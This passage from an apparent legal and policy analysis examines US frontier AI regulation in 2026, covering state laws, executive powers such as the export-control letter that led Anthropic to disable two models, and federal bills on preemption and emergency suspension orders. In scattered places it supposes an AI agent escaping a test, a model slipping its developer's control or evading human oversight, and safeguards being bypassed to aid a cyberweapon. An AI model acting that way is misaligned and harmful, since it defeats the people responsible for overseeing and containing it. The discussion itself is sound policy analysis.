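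The national figures are harder to interpret. In June, the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) described states as increasingly regulating AI despite the order, but Brennen's count suggests a small decline. States had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states enacting them had fallen from 39 to 29, though ten of the states without a new law were still in session.

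If the threat to broadband money explained the decline, the states with the most to lose should have been the most cautious. Whether they were depends on how California is counted. States without a new AI law had an average of $921 million in BEAD funding, compared with $742 million for states that had passed one. But California has since enacted AI laws, and Brennen calculated that moving it into the second group would change the averages to $780 million for states without a new law and $874 million for states with one. The parties did not differ much either, with AI laws passed in 61% of the states under full Republican control and 69% of those under full Democratic control.

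Federal pressure may have had more effect on what the laws cover. Brennen found legislators in both parties turning to child safety and data centers, which the order exempted from its proposed preemption. Both subjects would have drawn attention anyway, because parents were worried about chatbots and residents about their electricity bills.

Few states have acted on frontier models in 2026. Connecticut protected whistleblowers at frontier developers but did not require risk assessments, incident reports or audits. But Illinois enacted its audit requirement seven months after Trump's order.

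## What the federal executive can require without Congress

On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to shut off its two most powerful models worldwide. The administration acted under a 2018 export law, without a new act of Congress. The episode weakens the argument's unstated premise that only Congress and the state legislatures could regulate AI more strictly.

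A president needs a legal basis for giving orders to private companies. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power. For AI, the most likely sources of authority are laws that Congress wrote with other problems in mind: the Defense Production Act, the Federal Trade Commission Act, and the laws on export controls, emergency economic powers and procurement.

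### The 2023 reporting rule

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct industry toward national defense needs. Section 705 lets him demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can support the military.

President Biden relied on the act in Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that the states later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities. Owners of very large computing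 clusters also had to report.

This rule required disclosure during development, and it applied earlier in that process than most of SB 53's duties because it covered plans. But it set no safety standard, and the public would have learned little from it because the act lets the government keep such reports confidential. The maximum punishment for a willful violation was a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

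The rule fit the statute fairly well, because the military depends increasingly on commercial AI and the government routinely surveys defense suppliers. A critic could object that permanent monitoring of commercial models for safety is not a study of industrial capacity. No court ruled on the question. The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey and in September 2024 proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), which ended the reporting duty.

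The act also lets the president require companies to fill defense orders first and allocate scarce materials and facilities. An administration might try to slow AI research by allocating chips to other uses. Because the act is meant to secure production rather than prevent it, a court would probably object.

### Export controls and the letter to Anthropic

The Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Under its "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a French engineer in San Francisco counts as exporting it to France. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has often used such letters to restrict chip sales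 to China.

The letter of June 12 required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the partner had found only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

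On June 26, Commerce let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On June 30, it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

The legal basis was plausible but thin. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies several weaknesses:

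- The statute covers "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not identify the items for which Anthropic's models were needed.
- Customers use the models remotely, and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had treated remote use of software as outside export controls.
- One of the regulations cited concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia. The letter applied to every foreign person in the world.

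The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which would bring remote access under export controls. The bill suggests that its supporters doubted Commerce already had the power to do this.

Even if the courts accepted Commerce's reading, export law would be poorly suited to regulating AI safety. It regulates who may have access to a technology, so it gives Commerce no general power to make a developer test a model or improve its safeguards. It also leaves Americans free to use the model. The letter worked as a ban on release only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and a developer that could do so could keep serving Americans. A strict license requirement could also slow development by excluding foreign researchers, who, Rozenshtein points out, might include the people needed to fix the problem.

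### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI invoked the act to have American cloud companies report foreign customers who rented computing power to train large models. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement this requirement.

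The act is much better suited to that purpose than to regulating an American company that trains a model for American customers. An administration could argue that foreign spies may steal the weights, or that the company has foreign investors, but either argument would stretch a sanctions law to cover domestic safety regulation. The act also does not let the president restrict the exchange of "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, and a developer could argue that it also covers a chatbot's answers.

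### Government contracts

As a customer, the executive branch can set conditions that it cannot impose as a regulator. A 1949 procurement statute lets the president set policies for economical and efficient federal buying. Like California, he could make outside testing a condition of purchase. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, so contract terms already cover choices that companies make in training.

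A condition on federal contractors must have some connection to efficient purchasing. When Biden required contractors to vaccinate their workers in 2021, three federal appeals courts kept the mandate blocked, although a fourth sided with the government. A requirement to test a model that the government will use has a closer connection to purchasing than a limit on all of a company's research.

The government can also use its purchasing power to discourage caution. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. Rozenshtein calls the designation "legally dubious", and Anthropic challenged it in court.

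### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. To prove that a practice is unfair, it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the benefits. The FTC could have brought a case much like California's over the Hugging Face attack.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has changed how companies build AI before. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and its orders must be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order to maintain a "reasonable" data security program because the order did not tell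 the company what to do. An order to develop AI with reasonable care would have the same defect.

The FTC can also write rules for a whole industry, but it must follow a slow procedure and show that the practice it targets is widespread. Its authority is best suited to false safety promises and harm to users. A danger inside a laboratory that has not yet hurt anyone is much harder to describe as a likely injury to consumers.

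### Testing by agreement

CAISSI, the main federal body that tests frontier models, has no power to require developers to provide them. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until September 2026, when Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Commerce Department, 2026).

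According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assesses foreign models, and helps industry write voluntary standards. Its agreements with developers are also voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the center has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on May 5, 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the new agreements allow testing before and after release, and developers may supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

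A draft executive order would have required a 90-day review before a model's release, but Trump rejected it on May 21 because he worried it could weaken the country's lead in AI, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. In Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, he instead asked companies to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used a different authority to impose a license requirement on Anthropic.

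The review covers only models that pass a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. It would exclude a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens or automating AI research but mediocre at hacking. Because the 30 days are tied to release, a developer could also use a model internally for months before anyone in government saw it.

The administration finalized the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the design because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

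On September 29 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to further voluntary standards, including independent audits and safeguards against AI systems hacking other systems. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to webindia123's *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026). It may also have a little legal force, because if a company publicly promised an audit and never arranged one, the FTC or a state attorney general could call the promise deceptive.

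Companies may also cooperate because they know what happened to Anthropic. On June 26, while the export controls were still in force, another developer limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company called this a "short-term step", according to Mayer Brown. Such pressure can delay a release, but only if officials want to apply it and have the means to judge the model. By November the testing center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff were also reporting informally to a White House office, which makes political influence over its findings harder to rule out.

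### How courts read old statutes

For forty years, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about whether regulators could make herring boats pay for the observers they had to carry. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find that Congress left a choice to the agency, but not just because the statute is ambiguous. Judges would apply the same test to a federal rule making AI developers host and pay for evaluators, and none of the five statutes mentions anything like that requirement.

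The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle to the most ambitious rules. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court rejected a plan to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal, holding that an agency claiming power over a matter of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. A licensing system for all frontier models would very likely count as such a matter, given the money at stake and the number of AI bills that Congress has considered without passing. Requiring reports under the Defense Production Act is much safer, because the act expressly lets the president demand them.

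Courts may be more lenient when the government invokes national security, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency powers act does not authorize tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. In dissent, Justice Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

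Export controls are harder to challenge in court than most federal rules. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on suing agencies, and Congress exempted export control decisions from the act's judicial review provisions. A challenger must usually show that the government plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June letter, but the government's quick retreat made a ruling on the letter's legality less likely. Commerce could therefore use the same tool again without knowing whether a court would uphold it.

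### What a later president can undo

Trump was able to end the 2023 reporting duty by signing an order because the duty rested on an executive order and an unfinished regulation. A final regulation usually lasts longer because an agency must give reasons for repealing it and normally has to invite public comment first.

But a president can also decline to enforce a regulation. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of some advanced models under export controls. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and, according to Mayer Brown, its policy was not to enforce it in the meantime. A statute would partly solve this problem because only Congress could repeal it, though a president could still enforce it weakly.

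### The powers that need a statute

| Existing power | What it can probably require | What it does not provide |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Reports on training, security and test results | A safety standard |
| Export controls | Licenses for foreign access to weights, and perhaps to running models | Control over purely domestic training and use |
| Emergency economic powers | Reports on, or limits on, certain foreign transactions | General rules for American developers |
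| Procurement | Testing and security terms in federal contracts | Duties for companies that decline the contracts |
| FTC Act | Orders against deceptive claims and some careless practices | Advance approval of models |

Suppose an American company with only American employees is training a model that officials believe could escape the company's control. The president could demand the test results and threaten to cancel the company's federal contracts. But no statute obviously allows him to order the company to stop if it refuses. Export law would not apply until a foreign person got access, and the emergency powers act would require a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the company's property. The FTC would have to persuade a judge that consumers were likely to be hurt.

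The executive therefore appears to need a new statute to require every developer to get a license to train or release a frontier model, to set binding safety standards for the whole industry, or to exercise a general power to halt training or block a domestic release. Rozenshtein thinks that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must create "a proper framework with meaningful standards and a defined process". Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models, but with protection against arbitrary decisions and political favoritism.

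Without Congress, the executive can tighten regulation mainly by demanding information and acting against particular companies. The June letter was harsher than any penalty in current state frontier AI laws, but it set no rule for other developers to follow.

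## Federal bills on frontier AI safety

The executive branch has no clear power to license frontier models or halt their training, and only Congress can give it one. Members of Congress have drafted several frontier safety bills since June 2026. Most would require outside checks on developers, and the newer ones would let the government stop a dangerous model. The sharpest disagreement is over whether states could still set stricter rules.

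| Proposal | Who is covered | Strongest duty during development | Enforcers | Effect on state law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework that covers internal use | Federal government and state attorneys general | Bars laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft |
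| FRONTIER Act (July) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Obey an emergency order to suspend development | Commerce Department, federal and state attorneys general | Bars state rules on three subjects, with no end date | In committee |
| Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act (November) | Frontier developers | Obey corrective orders | Federal government | Preserves stronger state laws | Summary, with text to follow |
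| SAFE AI Act (November) | Frontier developers | Obey an emergency order to stop a dangerous model | Federal government | Sets a floor | Outline |
| Senate talks (September) | Developers of the most capable models | Design models with the goal of preventing catastrophe | Federal government, subject to court challenge | Overrides state laws | No published text |

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on June 4 as a 269-page discussion draft. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. Violations could bring penalties of up to $1 million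 a day. California and New York had already enacted similar duties, with much lower penalties, and Illinois's legislature had just passed its own.

In return, states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them. In a document, Trahan's office named some of the affected laws, including AB 2013, the California training-data law that xAI is fighting in court. The office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the federal version. Roll Call points out that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

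Supporters wanted "a clear national standard for how AI models are developed", according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte). Their argument is good because a company trains a model once for the whole country, and a federal rule would bind developers in every state without the constitutional doubts that surround a California rule on training in Texas.

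Critics mostly objected to the draft's preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a federal ceiling. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, even Bullock (2026), who wants Congress to act, thought the draft's "sweeping preemption" would make it do more harm than good, although he judged it the best federal framework on frontier safety so far.

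### The FRONTIER Act

Nobody has introduced the full draft, but its sponsors turned the parts on frontier models into a separate bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925. The House sent it to two committees the same day.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and divides their developers into three tiers. Developers in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the lower ones.

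- **Every frontier developer** must publish a transparency report when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **A large developer** must also publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly compliance auditor, register with the Commerce Department, and regularly send it a summary of risks from internal use. This tier begins at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
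- **A very large developer** must also hire a licensed verifier to judge its safeguards continually. This tier begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over three years.

Much of this copies the state laws, but the definition of an incident is wider, so a loss of control is reportable even if it hurts nobody. The attack on Hugging Face would have been reportable if the OpenAI models involved were above the computing threshold, but the New York and Illinois laws would probably not have required a report.

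A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must address but lets each company decide how strict to be on each one. The federal minimums could limit that freedom. The federal bill itself also mostly lists subjects, so how much stricter the frameworks became would depend on the Under Secretary.

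#### Verifiers who judge adequacy

The licensed federal verifier would have to decide at least every six months whether a developer's safeguards were good enough, considering internal use as well as release. An Illinois auditor cannot make that judgment. If a model succeeds in 40% of its hacking attempts and its developer's framework forbids release only at 50%, the auditor would confirm that the company had followed its rule.

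The bill's test for "good enough" is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test can be lenient for a valuable product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model will produce $500 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if the company had refused to spend $1 billion on a precaution that would have halved the risk, reducing the expected loss by $50 billion. A duty of reasonable care, like the one in SB 1047, would almost certainly require the precaution.

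The bill also leaves unclear what happens when a company fails verification. The verifier must recommend corrections, the company has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The company can owe $1 million a day for failing to answer or for misrepresenting what it has done. But the bill doesn't clearly require the company to carry out the recommendations, although the Under Secretary's rules might.

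The company would also choose its own licensed verifier, which would give verifiers a reason to be lenient. Families could win a lawsuit against a verifier over a catastrophe only by proving willful misconduct. The main penalty for careless work would be losing the license, which the Under Secretary would have to revoke if a verifier missed serious failures in the models it checked.

#### The power to stop development

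The strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The company would normally get a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary could act without warning if the danger was too urgent. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making new findings. An order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. Disobeying an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

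These limits would give developers more protection than Anthropic had in June, when an export-control letter led it to shut off two models. The Secretary would have to give reasons, state the conditions for lifting the order, and justify it at a prompt hearing. The section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the administration cited such a risk in another letter like the one Anthropic received, the company receiving it could ask a court to declare it unenforceable.

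The protection has gaps. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final order followed it. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire, a company could lose weeks of business without getting an ordinary review in court. The bill also defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Under a literal reading, the Secretary would have to show only that a chance of disaster already existed, not that disaster was near, though a judge might reasonably interpret "imminent" to require more.

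#### Who escapes

The 10^26 threshold would exempt most of Anthropic's 2026 models, as it does under the state laws. The Under Secretary must review the threshold every two years and consider improvements in efficiency, but may only raise it, so lowering it as training becomes more efficient would require another act of Congress.

Some startups would also be exempt from the heavier duties. A company that had spent $3 billion in three years on developing a very powerful model, but had sold nothing, would not be a "large" developer because its revenue would be below $50 million. It would need no safety framework or auditor, though the Secretary could still order it to stop. AB 1 covers such companies because it counts only research spending.

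### What the FRONTIER Act would take from states

The sponsors narrowed the preemption over seven weeks of feedback, according to Capitol Releases, but also removed its three-year limit. The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets.

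California could argue that the word "new" excludes SB 53's duties, which have applied since January 2026. The summary supports the opposite reading, and a court would probably give it some weight, but judges interpret the words that Congress enacts. The sponsors could avoid a lawsuit by naming the state laws in the bill.

All three areas concern information, so the bill does not expressly displace a state law that requires a developer to stop. It would block milder state rules, such as AB 1's requirements for embedded evaluators and 24-hour incident reports. States might keep their strictest rules, because the list does not include AB 1's emergency orders or SB 27's cap on the computing that developers use for research.

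Developers would surely challenge that result, arguing that Congress designed a careful federal procedure for stopping dangerous models and that a state official who stopped one without following it would defeat the plan. The Supreme Court accepted an argument of this kind in *Geier*, the airbag case. California could reply that Congress listed what it wanted to displace and did not include this, and that the bill makes the procedure exclusive only for federal officials. The state's argument is respectable, but building a regulatory system on it would be risky.

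Even if the strict powers survived, a state would find them hard to use without information. It would struggle to enforce a cap on research computing, for example, if it could not make companies report how they use their chips or let anyone verify the figures. States would depend on what the federal government shared. Their attorneys general could choose to receive the federal incident reports and the verifiers' assessments. They could also sue for the federal penalties, but a suit by the U.S. attorney general over the same violations would pause theirs.

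A federal law could also preempt state laws before its own rules take effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that enacting preemption before the slower, substantive parts of a federal system exist "risks a gap". The July bill would create one. If the president signed it on March 1, 2027, its preemption would apply that day, but the Commerce Department would have until August 28 to set up a channel for incident reports, and developers would have until March 1, 2028, to publish their frameworks. The duty to hire a verifier would begin at least a year after the first suitable verifier is licensed, so it might not apply until 2029. Congress could prevent the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement starts.

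### One deadline under a floor, a ceiling and a freeze

Suppose a state requires developers to report incidents within 24 hours, as AB 1 would, while a federal law allows 15 days, as the June draft did. A developer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday, June 7, 2027, that an AI agent has escaped from a test.

| Federal law | When the developer must report | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | To the state by 9 a.m. on June 8, and to the federal government by June 22 | Penalize the developer if it misses the June 8 deadline |
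| Ceiling | To the federal government by June 22 | Nothing under its own reporting law |
| Three-year freeze that began on March 1, 2027 | To the federal government by June 22, if the federal duty has started; otherwise no deadline | Nothing until March 1, 2030, when it can enforce the 24-hour rule again |

Under a federal floor, the two laws do not conflict, because the developer can obey both by reporting early. It may have to send the state an incomplete report on Tuesday and correct it later. If it operates in several states with different deadlines, its staff will have to meet the shortest one.

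If the federal law were a ceiling, the developer would have two more weeks to report. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so a report on the fifteenth day would have come far too late to help contain it. The state might not get a report at all unless the federal law provided for sharing it with the state.

A freeze has the same immediate effect as a ceiling, but the state law stays on the books, so legislators would not have to pass it again in 2030. However, three years is a long time in the AI industry, and legislators could not be sure of getting their power back afterward because Congress could extend the freeze.

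A federal law that preempts state rules can be stricter than the rules it replaces. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act cut the June draft's incident-reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents, so California developers would have to report those sooner whether or not the federal law let states set shorter deadlines. If it did not, California could not later adopt a 24-hour deadline.

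### The floor proposals of November 19

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act. In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, she promised to release the full text later. The revision adds corrective orders, uses assigned evaluators, and preserves stronger state laws.

The first two changes address weaknesses in the July bill. A corrective order could turn an evaluator's recommendation into a legal duty, and an evaluator who does not depend on being chosen by the company has less reason to please it. Both changes also bring the federal bill closer to AB 1, which California legislators introduced less than three weeks later.

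The third change matters most for the states because it would make the July bill's rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports a minimum that states could exceed, rather than a maximum. California could keep its 24-hour deadline if AB 1 passed. Courts would still have to decide what "stronger" means for rules that are stricter in one way and looser in another, such as a state rule that demands incident reports within a day but covers only incidents that injure someone. A clause that let companies comply with both laws wherever possible would avoid many of these disputes.

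Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and let the government stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling". Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

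Maloy's support shows that the dispute over state power does not follow party lines. She said the bill would leave room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Nine months earlier, the White House had helped stop a frontier safety bill in Utah's Republican legislature.

Advocacy groups had asked the Senate for something similar in September. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The signers, who ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, warned Congress not to trade strong state laws for "weaker federal standards". The July bill would not have satisfied them, although it offered an outside judgment on whether a company's safeguards were adequate, which no state had offered.

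### The Senate talks

Senate negotiators have discussed a bill that would set a stricter standard for AI developers and override state AI laws more broadly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of talks among John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The bill would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court.

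The Senate negotiators are considering a duty of care, which California did not adopt because Governor Newsom vetoed a bill containing one in 2024. The duty would be a binding safety rule, and it would apply during development because it concerns design. But the power to block a release would do little about a model that a company uses only to build its successor. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders cover that case.

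How strict the bill would be depends on questions the senators had not settled in September, including who would run the safety tests and how much power the government would have to block a release. Klobuchar said that any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Cruz described the work as addressing biological and nuclear threats, and a bill limited to those threats would not cover an AI agent that escapes and attacks computer networks.

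Cruz had championed the 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI, which included no federal safety rules to replace theirs. His part in these talks suggests that some supporters of preemption now accept that they will have to offer such rules in return.

### Bills to require approval or ban superintelligence

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a more drastic measure in 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would keep advanced AI systems out of interstate and foreign commerce until they met federal safety criteria. The Department of Energy would run the testing program, which would include outside evaluations and red-teaming, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

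The FRONTIER Act would let a company proceed unless the Secretary finds an imminent danger, while Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would make the company wait until the government was satisfied. Waiting would protect the public better when nobody understands a new model well, but a slow or understaffed department could hold up safe models for months. The department would also have to write good criteria in a field with few reliable tests. ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) presents the program partly as a way to gather evidence for later regulation.

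In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. A ban would be stricter than any cap or approval process, but regulators would need a way to identify the projects it covers before they succeed. California's proposed moratorium on self-improving AI has the same problem. Developers do not know exactly what a model will be able to do until they train it, so a workable ban would have to forbid something measurable, such as training with more than a certain amount of computing power.

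### Which proposals are stricter than state law

The July version of the FRONTIER Act is the most useful federal bill to compare with the states' rules because its text is complete.

| | Enacted state frontier laws | AB 1, proposed | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Where the heaviest duties begin | $500 million in revenue in a year | $100 million in frontier research spending in a year | $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
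| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside check | Compliance audit in Illinois from 2028 | State-assigned embedded evaluators | Compliance audit, plus a licensed verifier who judges adequacy at very large developers |
| Power to suspend development | None | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for reporting violations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | | $1 million for each day |

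The FRONTIER Act is stricter than every enacted state law because it would have an outsider judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate and would let the government halt development. Its penalties for a continuing violation are also much larger. A company that filed an incident report 30 days late could owe $30 million.

AB 1 would cover more models and companies than the July bill and require faster reports. Unlike the July bill, it also names recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. The two bills give officials broadly similar powers to stop a model. Trahan's revision might match or exceed AB 1 in some respects, but the strength of its corrective orders depends on details such as who can issue them and how quickly a company must obey. No federal bill compared here includes continuing limits on research computing like those in SB 27.

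Members of both parties have written a bill that goes beyond all the enacted state laws, which gives practical support to premise 3 of the argument, that Congress can impose stricter rules. But on December 7 California legislators introduced bills that go further than the federal bill in several respects, so strict federal proposals do not show that strict regulation has to be federal.

### The Congress that meets in January 2027

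Voters elected a new House and about a third of the Senate on November 3. The new Congress convenes on January 3, and any bill the current Congress has not passed by then expires. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and the committees would have to start over. The sponsors could replace the July text with Trahan's revision, which would force the bill's supporters to choose whether federal law should be a ceiling or a floor for state rules.

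Committees are a serious obstacle. In the House, the July bill went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and each can delay or rewrite its part. In the Senate, Cruz canceled a committee vote planned for the summer, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation.

Most bills also need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Neither party has held that many seats since 2010, so these bills need support from both. Congress can pass budget measures with a simple majority, which is why opponents of state AI laws attached their 2025 moratorium to one. But budget measures must deal primarily with spending and taxes, so a bill whose main purpose is to set safety rules would not qualify.

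The Senate's 60-vote rule encourages a trade of federal safety duties for limits on state law, but the trade is hard to make. AI companies have less reason to support a federal floor, which adds new duties without relieving them of state ones. Legislators who trust their own states more than Washington oppose a federal ceiling, which would preempt stricter state laws. The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 showed how unpopular preemption can be when Congress offers nothing in return. A narrow ceiling, with strong federal duties that start before state laws end, might win enough support from both groups to pass.

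States' experience suggests that Congress may weaken the duties in these bills to pass them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. Both governors who insisted on milder laws were Democrats in states their party controls. A divided Senate would find it harder to agree on strict rules than those legislatures did.

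The president would also have to sign the bill or allow it to become law, unless two-thirds of each house overrode a veto. In his March framework, Trump asked Congress to bar state rules on AI development and opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules. A bill that sets minimum standards and lets states exceed them contradicts the first request. The July bill comes closer to meeting that request, but its sponsors would have to persuade the White House that an under secretary in the Commerce Department is not the kind of regulator it opposed. Trump might also object to limits on his options in an emergency.

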